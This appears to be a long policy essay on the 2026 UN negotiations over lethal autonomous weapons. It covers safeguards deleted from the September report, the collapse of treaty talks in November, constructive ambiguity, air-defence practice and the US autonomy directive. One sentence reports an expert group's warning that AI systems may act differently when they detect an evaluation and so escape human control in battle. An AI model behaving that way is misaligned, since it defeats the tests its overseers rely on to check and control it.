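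The text then lost several safeguards. The Washington Post described the final stage using documents and three people familiar with the talks, and other news organisations relayed its account. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively during the last 15 hours. The UN's cameras were off and campaigners had left the room, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The two governments each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deletions included a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026).

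This anonymous account of a closed meeting deserves some caution, but public statements support it. On Thursday Armenia was still welcoming the draft's safeguards on reliability. The adopted report does not mention reliability, so the safeguards must have been deleted within the next day and a half. Human Rights Watch also named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The published accounts do not show which of the two governments was responsible for which deletions.

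On Friday evening In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction in which a meeting continues past its deadline but officially remains on the same day. Delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday, but he later gave the date of adoption as Friday 4 September.

### The two central paragraphs of the September report

The agreed description of an autonomous weapon, in paragraph 25 of the adopted report as reproduced by EJIL: Talk!, covers any combination of weapons and components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. The word "capable" broadens the description considerably. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day that a weapon's purpose and main function do not matter, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on them.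 Sari points out that a sensor or computer merely able to contribute to an attack might then count as a component of a weapon. States might have to check its legality under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the provision that gave the campaign group its name. Sari finds it unclear whether governments intended this.

In den Bosch also explained a new phrase, "specific group of targets". People who decide to attack a particular enemy formation have chosen a specific group. But if they choose a category, such as armoured vehicles, and the machine decides which objects to attack, the system still counts as autonomous.

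This affects the loitering munition with the 10-kilometre search square. A crew that sends it after any armoured vehicle in the square is using an autonomous weapon as the report describes one, while a crew that sends it after one tank column already found by surveillance has chosen a specific group. Because the same munition can do both, it seems always to be an autonomous weapon under a test of capability, but under the exception for specific groups it may stop being one when the crew names a column. The chair's explanation was spoken and appears in the meeting record, not in paragraph 25, so governments will probably argue about the issue again.

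The paragraphs on the human role also changed. In den Bosch later summarised them as requiring control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and as specifying how people exercise that control and judgment. The United Nations transcript garbles the phrase once, but "control and human judgment" appears later in the same sentence, and Turkey used the same words when it recorded its narrow reading of the report.

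The December draft used a different order, "human judgement and control", in which "human" most naturally describes both nouns. In the later phrase it describes only "judgment", so a government could argue that a computer may exercise the control. Human Rights Watch anticipated this problem and asked on 1 September for "human" to be linked to both nouns. Its summary of the adopted report nevertheless refers to "human control and judgment", so the broader reading is still in use.

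### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, while a dozen states wanted the protocol within a year. Løvold tracked the wording for the rest of the week.

By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another sentence suggested that the result would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

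On Friday afternoon the text on screen in the closed meeting referred to a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. During the night the majority changed this to a plain "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. At about 2 a.m. the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. both were gone, and the group was to "elaborate" an instrument. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting.

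The parties had used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, but its object changed from "possible measures" to "an instrument", which made the mandate a little more definite than the one from five years earlier. The new mandate also kept the year 2028 from the majority's proposal, as its end date, but not the commitment to make the result binding.

### The changes of wording side by side

The table compares the main wordings before and after the changes of 2026.

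| Earlier wording | Later wording | Who sought the change | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components "functionally integrated" with the weapon | Components "operating together" | The chair, to avoid a term that delegations understood differently | A test of which components belong to the weapon |
| "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | Not known; the US had tried to remove "human control" in March | The clear link between "human" and "control" |
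| States "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Deleted | The chair, after delegations objected to "shall" | A duty that applies before anyone uses the weapon |
| Capabilities and effects "are understood" | They "can be understood" | The chair | The requirement that somebody actually understands them |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (absent in December 2025, present on 1 September 2026) | Deleted | The US and Russia | Properties that testers can check |
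| Due regard for ethical considerations | Deleted | The US and Russia | A reason for restraint beyond the law |
| Human review of targets selected by AI | Deleted | The US and Russia | A check before the strike |
| References to design and development | Deleted | States including Russia and the US | Attention to choices made before deployment |
| International law, "in particular" the law of war | The law of war only, as Human Rights Watch reads it | States including Russia and the US | Human rights law as a further standard |
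| "Protocol" | "Instrument" | The majority, as a concession to Russia and the US | The commitment to a binding result |
| "Including prohibitions and restrictions" | Deleted | Russia | Any minimum content |
| "Negotiate" | "Elaborate" | Russia | The commitment to treaty negotiations |

Six of the twelve changes are plain deletions. Governments can often agree to leave out a sentence they dispute, since each remains free to hold its own view of the subject. The change to the description of the weapon is an exception, because the looser wording may cover more equipment.

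The United States did not get everything it wanted either. It had tried to remove "human control" in March, but "control" was still in the text in September, though in a weaker position. Some of the deletions are also defensible on legal grounds. Some delegations complained that parts of the draft used terms with no agreed meaning in the law of war, and a lawyer might reasonably worry about presenting them as if they had one. But the group could have kept such terms as new recommendations, since nothing in the report was binding.

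### The arithmetic of a veto

A simple calculation shows why 128 vetoes are a problem even among governments that mostly agree. Suppose each party accepts a given clause with probability 0.99 and decides independently of the others. The probability that all of them accept is 0.99 multiplied by itself 128 times:

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

A clause that each government is almost certain to accept would therefore fail nearly three times out of four. If each government were 95 per cent likely to accept it, the clause would pass about once in 700 attempts. It would have an even chance only if each were about 99.5 per cent likely to accept it.

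The model cannot be right as it stands. If there were ten such clauses, also independent of each other, the chance of adopting them all would be under three in a million, yet the group adopted about twenty paragraphs in September. Governments' decisions depend on each other, because they consult allies, follow regional groups and hesitate to object alone. They also trade, accepting one paragraph in return for a change to another, so whether one clause is adopted affects whether others are.

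A more realistic model has a few governments that are hard to persuade. Suppose 126 parties are certain to accept the clause and the other two each have a 53 per cent chance of accepting it. The clause again passes about 28 per cent of the time. Winning over one of the two holdouts would raise that to 53 per cent, whereas in the first model winning over any one government completely would raise the chance of success only from 27.6 to 27.9 per cent. Everyone therefore bargains with the holdouts, who can demand large concessions. The events of September and November look much more like the second model.

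Neither calculation accounts for redrafting. A chair who expects an objection changes the clause until the objector will accept it. Agreement becomes more likely as the clause loses content, so a veto's effect may be visible only in the earlier drafts.

The size of the majority makes little difference to this. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, counted 66 parties ready to negotiate, and the figure reached 70 in September. Jurist reported that the coalition counted 98 states during the November conference, but that number is not directly comparable because it includes states that were only "open to" a binding instrument. Seventy is also short of the 86 votes that a two-thirds rule would require if every party voted, so the proposal could have failed in September under that rule too.

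The veto also gave some parties more leverage than others. Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium had the same right to object as Russia and the United States, and on 3 September all three warned against diluting the text further. It was diluted anyway, and they did not block it, because having no report was worse for them than having a weak one. A government that is content with existing law loses much less when talks fail, so its threat to object is easier to believe. Russia and the United States still had something to lose, since Russia in particular wanted the subject to stay within the CCW, and this may be why they accepted a report at all.

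### Progress or failure

In den Bosch called the September report a "monumental result", and the United Kingdom called it a significant milestone. The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the November conference, described the conference's outcome as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The US delegation praised the draft of 3 September, written before the last deletions, as a basis for further work, but in November it argued for voluntary norms over a treaty.

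The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it would delay prohibitions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

The two sides were judging the September report from different starting points. It is an advance on 2019, when the parties could agree on little more than human responsibility. It contains a description of the weapons, a list of prohibitions and a requirement for some form of control, and no party objected to any of it. But it is clearly weaker than the draft of 1 September or the protocol that the majority proposed in November.

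The critics are right that armies face no new legal limit, and the convention's recent record gives little reason to expect one soon. The CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny. The parties did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it is mainly about clearing unexploded munitions after a war. A single party will be able to stop any instrument the group writes by 2028 from becoming binding.

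## Why governments preferred an open term

A few governments wanted to keep the required amount of human control vague, and the consensus rule let them. Many supporters of a treaty were also content to leave the amount open. Open wording appeals to both sides in a negotiation, partly because its disadvantages appear later.

### The uses of open wording

Constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators leave open on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. The standard example is Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council adopted after the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Its English text calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because the text omits "the" before "territories", Israel could read it as meaning some of the territories while Arab governments read it as meaning all of them, and people have argued about the omission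 for nearly sixty years.

A government that accepts an open text gets an agreement now, avoids losing the argument in public, and keeps the chance that later practice will favour its reading. Suppose supporters of a strict reading and supporters of a loose one each think their own has a 60 per cent chance of eventually prevailing. Both would rather sign than fight over the definition, although the two chances add up to 120 per cent, so at least one side must be too optimistic. Their disagreement becomes a problem when a case comes up whose outcome depends on which reading is applied.

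The draft description of an autonomous weapon exempted weapons whose target or group of targets people had chosen, but not weapons for which people had only set the targets' characteristics. When the expert group opened its last session on 31 August 2026, Norway's delegate said it was not entirely clear how the two provisions fitted together, but called this "constructive ambiguity that we can address in our future work", according to the United Nations transcript.

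Pakistan wanted to deal with it at once. Its delegate said that armies define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "tanks" could count as a specific group, the exception would be so broad that the description would leave out the weapons that had prompted the talks. Pakistan could accept the wording if the meeting record ruled out that reading. The chair's spoken explanation on 4 September did so, and a week later Ireland and Colombia treated it as part of the basis for further work. That settled part of the problem early, though a spoken explanation is weaker than words in the text.

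The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a more sympathetic account of unfinished agreement in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Those who want to protect an endangered species for its own sake can support the same law as those who want to protect it because it keeps an ecosystem stable or might yield a medicine. Leaving the reasons out saves time and lets people learn from later cases.

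Governments in Geneva could have reached an agreement of this kind, since people who disagreed about why control matters could still have accepted the same time limit on a loitering munition's search. In September they instead accepted the general words "control and human judgment" while disagreeing about what the words require of a particular weapon. Sunstein recognised this kind of agreement too, and thought it helped people write constitutions, since they can agree on freedom of speech before they agree on which speech it covers. But courts usually work out what a constitution means case by case, and nobody has that job under the September report.

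### What each government wanted from the wording

Russia accepts the need for human control, but its delegate told the September preparatory meeting that the forms of control "should be left up to states to decide". According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate also said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the harm war does, and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion.

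Russia wanted a narrow definition of the weapons but no common standard for controlling them. On 31 August it had asked for the description of the weapons to include the words "causing death to a person", so that the description would not cover attacks that only damaged infrastructure. Norway objected that nobody could then tell whether something was an autonomous weapon until after it had fired. Both of Russia's preferences reduce what an agreement could require of it.

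Turkey said in advance how it would interpret the open terms. On 31 August it complained that "should" kept turning into "must", and it asked the chair to restore a sentence saying that human control does not mean constant direct control. It also wanted a clause stating that the text created no new obligations. Its delegate argued that the chair had already said this himself, so there was no obstacle to writing it down.

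On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey put its interpretation on the record. It said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of war), according to the United Nations transcript. It also said that each "must" in the report applied to a state only to the extent of its existing obligations.

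This reading affects the report's paragraph on legal reviews of new weapons. Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the treaty that expressly requires such reviews, and it refused to acknowledge that the report's wording reflected settled customary law. On Turkey's reading, the paragraph requires nothing of it that it had not already accepted. The other governments adopted the report knowing that at least one party thought its central phrase added nothing.

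China has asked for a different order of work, with definitions first and negotiations afterwards. It supports a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", which means after governments have agreed on definitions and scope, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article from a law centre at the US military academy at West Point. In 2022 China proposed to prohibit only weapons that have all of these characteristics:

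- they are lethal
- they are fully autonomous, so that no human can intervene
- nobody can terminate them
- their effects are indiscriminate
- they evolve in ways that people do not control

This ban would cover only weapons that have all five characteristics. The loitering munition that searches a 10-kilometre square for armoured vehicles is lethal, and its crew can neither intervene nor call it back. But its recognition program does not change after launch, so China's ban would not cover it, even over a busy road. The ban would seem to add nothing to existing law, because it covers only some indiscriminate weapons and the law of war already prohibits them all. For weapons outside the ban, China asks for "appropriate" human involvement, a term as open as "meaningful".

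A government can reasonably want to define a subject before negotiating about it, since it cannot judge what it would give up under a rule without knowing which weapons the rule covers. China raised this worry on 31 August, when it asked the group to delete a sentence that it thought might bring missiles under the description. But China's condition is hard to meet because every party, including China, has to consent to the definition. China has been less opposed to the process than the United States and Russia. When 156 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution in November 2025 on completing the elements of an instrument, China abstained and the other two voted against it.

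The United States praised the September report for describing the weapons "in a flexible and clear way". Its delegate had asked for several wording changes to that description on 31 August, including "human beings" in place of "humans", arguing that "human" is generally an adjective. The Americans wanted more time on the law and on control, and their delegate asked for a mandate of several years, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and "voluntary exchanges among states on their practice". India also wanted more time and supported similar exchanges. By November the United States largely favoured letting states impose their own controls in line with the law of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

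The American approach could work somewhat like negligence law, in which courts defined "reasonable care" case by case. Armies that compared their rules on search areas, time limits and testing might find that they already agree on a good deal, and soldiers could follow a standard that came from practice. But in a negligence case, a judge can order the defendant to produce evidence. In a voluntary exchange, each government chooses what to disclose, and nobody rules on whether its practice is good enough. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

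Open wording also helped the governments that wanted a treaty, because they did not agree on what should be in it. Sri Lanka wanted an unconditional ban on weapons designed to target people, while Norway noted that such a ban was only one of several ways to deal with them. Cuba wanted meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life, from design to attack. The African parties asked for "meaningful human involvement" in decisions to use force, but also wanted to protect the lawful development of technology for their own defence. Switzerland was open to a mixture of binding and non-binding parts. An exact standard would have forced these governments to settle their differences before they faced Russia and the United States.

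Some governments also wanted wording that the main military powers could accept. Singapore shares the hope for binding rules but told the preparatory meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. Ukraine, which is at war, said judgement and control are "not absolute" and that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on states' readiness to accept it.

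Campaigners were flexible about the phrase "meaningful human control" for a different reason. Article 36 had already called it a placeholder. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for a ban on any weapon that by its nature people cannot meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch was willing to use the draft's phrase for the standard instead, because "the characterization is more important than the specific term". That flexibility makes sense if the text also describes what control involves. In September the GGE kept a version of the term but deleted much of the description, roughly the opposite of what Human Rights Watch had asked for.

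Treaty supporters did propose some content of their own. Brazil pointed out that a munition aimed at a specific target might search for hours or even days while the situation around the target changed. It therefore wanted to exempt a weapon from the description only if people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland supported this, and Norway and Peru were interested. But Brazil's proposal did not specify a number of hours, and Norway's delegate argued for starting with a broad description and narrowing it later, because "once a ceiling has been set, it is hard to change". The supporters planned to settle the limits during the negotiations, so the limits would stay open for as long as opponents kept the negotiations from starting.

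### Four explanations for the missing definition

Observers could explain the missing standard of control in at least four ways. Each leads to different expectations about what governments would do.

| Explanation | What governments would do if it were true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate vagueness | Notice an ambiguity and choose to keep it | Efforts to remove ambiguities |
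| Honest disagreement | Give legal or moral reasons that do not simply follow their military interests | Positions that match each country's arsenal |
| Technical uncertainty | Argue mainly about untested technology, and relax once they can revise the wording later | Disputes over things that engineers can already measure |
| Delay for military advantage | Keep resisting after the group has settled the wording | A willingness to negotiate once the wording is acceptable |

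Norway's remark and Turkey's statement for the record are direct evidence of deliberate vagueness. But delegates also worked hard to remove ambiguities. They spent most of a three-hour morning on the description of the weapons, and much of that time on whether "specific" belonged before "group" or before "targets". Governments made the description of the weapon more exact while leaving the required amount of control vague.

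Some of the disagreement was clearly honest. Britain supported the word order "control and human judgment" because it held that only humans exercise judgement, while states set up measures to control their systems. The African parties thought human judgement should come before control and inform it. Both are respectable views of the law, and Britain's view shows that a government could prefer this word order without wanting a computer to exercise the control.

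The argument over lethality is less clear. Austria and France opposed defining lethality because the law of war has no such category. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel wanted the description to refer to killing or lethal force. All five are major military powers or arms producers with an interest in a narrow description. But France, also a major arms producer, accepted the broad description and was willing to have a mandate for negotiations, so military interest explains only some of the positions.

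Technical uncertainty also contributed to the delay. The United States said the group still lacked a description partly because the technology was advancing so quickly. INHR, an organisation that runs expert dialogues between leading AI weapon states, told the group that some AI systems may behave differently when they detect an evaluation. If so, a weapon could pass a test of human control and still escape control in battle.

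But governments had already dealt with uncertainty in their description of the weapons, which ends with a clause that allows for future understandings and changes. They could have attached the same clause to a limit on how long a weapon may search. A loitering munition's range and flight time are ordinary engineering figures, so uncertainty about future AI is a poor reason for having no standard for weapons that exist today.

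If governments were delaying for military advantage, their resistance should have outlasted the argument about wording, and Russia's did. In November, according to hallway reports that Løvold relayed, Russia's head of delegation insisted that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. If that is right, no definition could have changed Russia's answer that week. Panama seems to have expected something like this. At the preparatory meeting, it proposed that the group meet for five days at most if the next mandate only allowed more discussion.

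A government's motive is harder to establish than its conduct. Russia has said that it sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and a government that sincerely believed this would also oppose negotiations. Comparing the different things a government has refused can help show its motive. If it worries mainly about the meaning of words, it should find it fairly easy to accept precise wording in a non-binding text. A government worried about committing itself to rules for uncertain technology should be able to accept talks on an instrument whose content is still open.

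According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States pressed in September for weaker wording even in a nonbinding report. In November, Russia refused to "negotiate" even an instrument whose legal status was undecided. Both countries had also opposed a timetable for binding rules. This looks like an effort to protect their freedom of action, though they could have wanted that freedom either for military advantage or because they sincerely believed existing law was enough.

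Turkey's legal argument gives governments some reason to be careful about precise words even in a non-binding report. Customary law depends partly on what states believe they are obliged to do, and such a report may later serve as evidence of that belief.

On the public record, deliberate openness is the best documented of the four explanations, and technical uncertainty is the weakest. Better evidence would have to come from inside governments. Their instructions to delegations would show whether they objected to particular words or to any agreement at all. Armies' internal rules would help test the claim of technical uncertainty. A government could not make that claim if it gave its own commanders exact limits on how long a weapon may search for targets while calling such limits premature in Geneva. If its internal rules were as vague as its public position, it might really not know what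 the limits should be.

### Whether the missing definition caused the deadlock

An October 2025 paper from a Singapore research institute, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025), listed two key disagreements: how to define the weapons and how to ensure human control over them. Liu thought the expert group might well fail to reach consensus, and that even if it succeeded, talks on a binding instrument might not start until after 2026.

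The group agreed, on paper, on a description of the weapons and on the need for control and human judgment. Eleven weeks later, the parties still could not agree to negotiate. If the lack of a definition had been the main obstacle, this partial agreement should have made it easier to start negotiations. Russia's objections on the last night were to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which concern whether governments would bargain over rules at all and whether the result would forbid anything. Løvold's account of the week includes no dispute over what an autonomous weapon is.

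Someone who blames the definition can reply that the group had defined the wrong thing. A traffic law can define a vehicle exactly and still need a speed limit. Pakistan had made much the same point on 31 August, when it called the description "a characterization, not a definition" that neither prohibits nor permits anything. The ICRC (2026), by contrast, called the draft a "workable and principled definition". But after the group adopted its report, the ICRC told the preparatory meeting that the report restated general rules and lacked the specific guidance that developers and users need. Mexico regretted that human judgment and control had no clearer definition, and Norway said that governments still had to determine "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie".

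Governments that agree a loitering munition is an autonomous weapon can still disagree about whether two hours is too long for it to search, or 100 square kilometres too large an area. A cautious government might not want to begin talks on a binding rule without some idea of how strict it would be, especially if an enemy already had such weapons.

The reply is right about what governments had left undefined, but it does not explain Russia's refusal. Governments usually find out how strict a rule will be by negotiating it. Russia could have joined the talks and still vetoed any limit under the consensus rule, so agreeing to negotiate would have committed it to very little. Nor did Russia ask for a clearer standard of control first, since it wanted each state to choose its own. The reply fits China better, because China had long made definitions a condition for negotiating. But in Løvold's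 account, it was Russia that would not accept the word "negotiate" on the last night.

The lack of a definition was also partly a result of the deadlock. Definitions require consensus, as rules do, so a government that opposes the rule can also block the definition. A more exact standard might even have strengthened the opposition. Suppose the chair had proposed that no weapon may search for targets for longer than one hour or over more than one square kilometre. A government could have checked its arsenal against those limits and seen which weapons it would lose, whereas it could accept "control and human judgment" without losing any.

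The open term probably did more to weaken the September report than to prevent a treaty. Because nobody had defined what control required, delegations could delete properties engineers can test and still tell their capitals that control was in the text. Turkey could join the consensus while stating that the phrase changed nothing. With an agreed standard, other governments could at least have shown what each deletion and national interpretation removed from it.

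## What armed forces did while the term stayed open

Armed forces' internal rules can help show whether governments really do not know how much control to require. The main US rule is public and dates from 2012, the year before governments took up the subject in Geneva. It sets no maximum time or area for a weapon's search, so it is no evidence that American commanders were following exact limits while American diplomats called such limits premature. Any such limits would be in the tactics and procedures for particular weapons.

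While diplomats left "meaningful human control" undefined, armed forces kept buying and using weapons with autonomous functions. Each weapon came with some level of human supervision, and over time those levels became a working definition of the term.

### How practice fills an open term

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that armed forces can change norms by what they do. An article on E-International Relations cites their work and defines norms as standards of appropriate action. It expects small changes in how armies use remote and automated weapons to shift those standards. For the ship's defensive gun described earlier, the process might run like this:

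1. A navy installs the gun because missiles arrive too fast for a crew to aim at them. An officer watches and can abort.
2. Crews train with the gun for years, other navies buy similar ones, and hardly anyone objects.
3. Officials and experts come to see an officer with an abort switch as a normal form of human control.
4. When somebody drafts a rule on autonomous weapons, the drafters word it so that the gun complies.
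5. A manufacturer offers a weapon with the same switch but a much wider use, and cites the gun as a precedent.

Armed forces could use automated weapons without deciding how much human control was enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems have for decades been able to engage targets without a person firing each shot. The Pentagon's 2012 rule did not require the department's most senior review for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases.

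### Research on air defences and loitering munitions

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied air defences, which have had automated functions for longer than most weapons, and catalogued 28 systems. *Meaning-less human control* (2021), a summary by the report's co-publisher, Drone Wars UK, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defences. Bode and Watts also examined well-known failures, including one in January 2020, when an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board.

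Summarizing the findings, Bode concludes that decades of developing, testing and using these systems gradually reduced meaningful human control over specific decisions to use force. Operators who once tracked aircraft themselves now mostly supervise a machine that does the tracking. Their small remaining task, judging whether the machine is wrong, is very hard because they sometimes have only seconds and must rely on information from the machine.

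Such supervision tends to weaken with practice. Suppose a system identifies 999 of every 1,000 targets correctly. An operator who always agrees with it will be right 999 times, and each success is a reason to agree again. When the error comes, the operator has had almost no practice at disagreeing.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) extended the research to loitering munitions developed since the 1980s. Bode and Watts argue on the ICRC's blog that these weapons set "problematic precedents" for human control. Crews usually approve each strike, according to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, but some munitions appear able to strike without approval. If so, human approval depends on how an army chooses to operate the weapon, and the army could stop requiring it without buying new equipment.

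A catalogue of technical features shows what a weapon can do, but not how a particular unit uses it. The failures became public because people died. An operator who stops a mistaken shot rarely makes the news, so a study of failures cannot show how often supervision works. Automation is also not always to blame. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it as climbing.

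It is also hard to show that precedent caused the change. Navies may have accepted less supervision because missiles became faster. Practice can also raise a standard, as it did when the Royal Air Force asked for a version of the Brimstone missile that let a person choose the target. The research is good evidence that light supervision became normal in air defence, but weaker evidence that governments will therefore accept the same level for weapons that go out and search for targets.

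### Weapons that choose targets and software that recommends them

Reports of "AI targeting" often fail to distinguish software that recommends targets from weapons that choose their own and can strike without any further decision. The software produces a list or a mark on a map, and a person still has to order the attack. The description that governments agreed in Geneva was written for the weapons. But the software can also leave people with little control. Someone who approves each suggestion as fast as it appears is doing nearly the same thing as the operator Article 36 described, who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

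Armies have used loitering munitions in combat, and Bode and Watts list cases in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. In March 2026 an article from the Lieber Institute reported that AI-enabled drones and targeting platforms with significant autonomous functions had been used in recent conflicts. It is much harder to establish that a particular munition selected a particular target by itself, because wreckage can show which model was used but usually not whether a person approved the strike.

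On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones it had smuggled into Russia on lorries. Its security service said that operators flew the drones by remote control and that some of those that lost their signal continued along planned routes with the help of AI. The attack and the damage to Russian bombers are well established, but the account of the AI comes from one of the warring parties. Even if this account is accurate, the AI took over only the flying, because people had already chosen which aircraft to attack.

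The best-known allegation of 2026 is that American forces planning operations against Iran selected targets with the Maven Smart System, running on Anthropic's Claude model. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets. Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet that relayed the reports, calls it a flight-control platform, which is a reason to treat its version with care. If the reports are true, planners used AI recommendations to help choose targets, which is different from a weapon attacking on its own.

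Sputnik, again citing Western media, also reported a change in American targeting doctrine. Under the current rules, people initiate an action. The revised doctrine reportedly describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates the action under human control, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require full autonomy. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the revision to several years of study. If the report is right, the doctrine would keep the words "human control" but drop one of Article 36's original requirements, that a person must start the attack.

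### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, set the first American standard, and a 2023 directive with the same title replaced it. Both require a weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but neither glossary defines the phrase. Because the standard concerns design, a weapon can meet it even if the commander exercises all of that judgement before launch.

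American officials have described the directive as stricter than it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel who said in 2021 that the policy required a person to authorise each engagement, and calls this "simply wrong". In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. But the directive sets out how to get approval for autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

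The department applies the standard to itself. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check the weapon's design, testing and legality. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Only government employees and serving members of the armed forces may sit on the working group that advises the reviewers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

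The department still interprets the standard for itself, though its process is more demanding than the one Menlove's lawyers wanted. The officials who sign are separate from the engineers who built the weapon, and they must sign twice. But nobody outside the department can see whether they have ever refused.

The directive is fairly clear about the two weapons compared earlier. The ship's gun is exempt from senior review because an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against incoming objects. The loitering munition needs the review if its crew sends it after any armoured vehicle in the 10-kilometre square. If it can only attack a tank column that the crew has already selected, it counts as semi-autonomous and goes through ordinary approval. A munition built to do both, a case the Geneva report left unclear, needs the senior review.

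The 2023 American directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a "specific target group", and excludes a general class or type of target. In September 2026, more than three years later, the chair in Geneva explained "specific group of targets" in nearly the same way. That doesn't prove that anyone copied the directive, but it is what one would expect from Bode and Huelss's argument.

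The main changes between the two versions of the directive went in different directions.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same | None |
| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe that matches the commander's intentions | A timeframe and a geographic area | Stricter |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that it does | Weaker, though more realistic |
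| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start choosing targets | No such rule | Small, since a weapon designed to do this needs senior review under either version |
| Exemptions for supervised defence | Crewed bases and platforms | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and defences located away from the base | Wider |
| Transparency | Traceable feedback on the system's status | Also technology and data that staff can audit and explain | Stricter |

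Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new version did not radically change the old one, which is fair with regard to the human role. But the 2023 directive also added transparency provisions, requiring technology that relevant staff can explain and incorporating principles under which military AI must be "traceable" and "reliable". These additions matter because they cover three of the four properties that American and Russian diplomats reportedly had removed from the Geneva report.

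The Pentagon evidently found those words usable in its own rules, so their vagueness is a poor explanation for the deletion. An American lawyer could answer that a department may adopt terms as policy even if they have no settled meaning in the law of war. But in Geneva, other governments could also have used the words to judge American weapons.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) cites the speed at which AI is changing as the reason for the yearly review. It also calls for faster adoption of AI and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the Geneva group adopted its report. In July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous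 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

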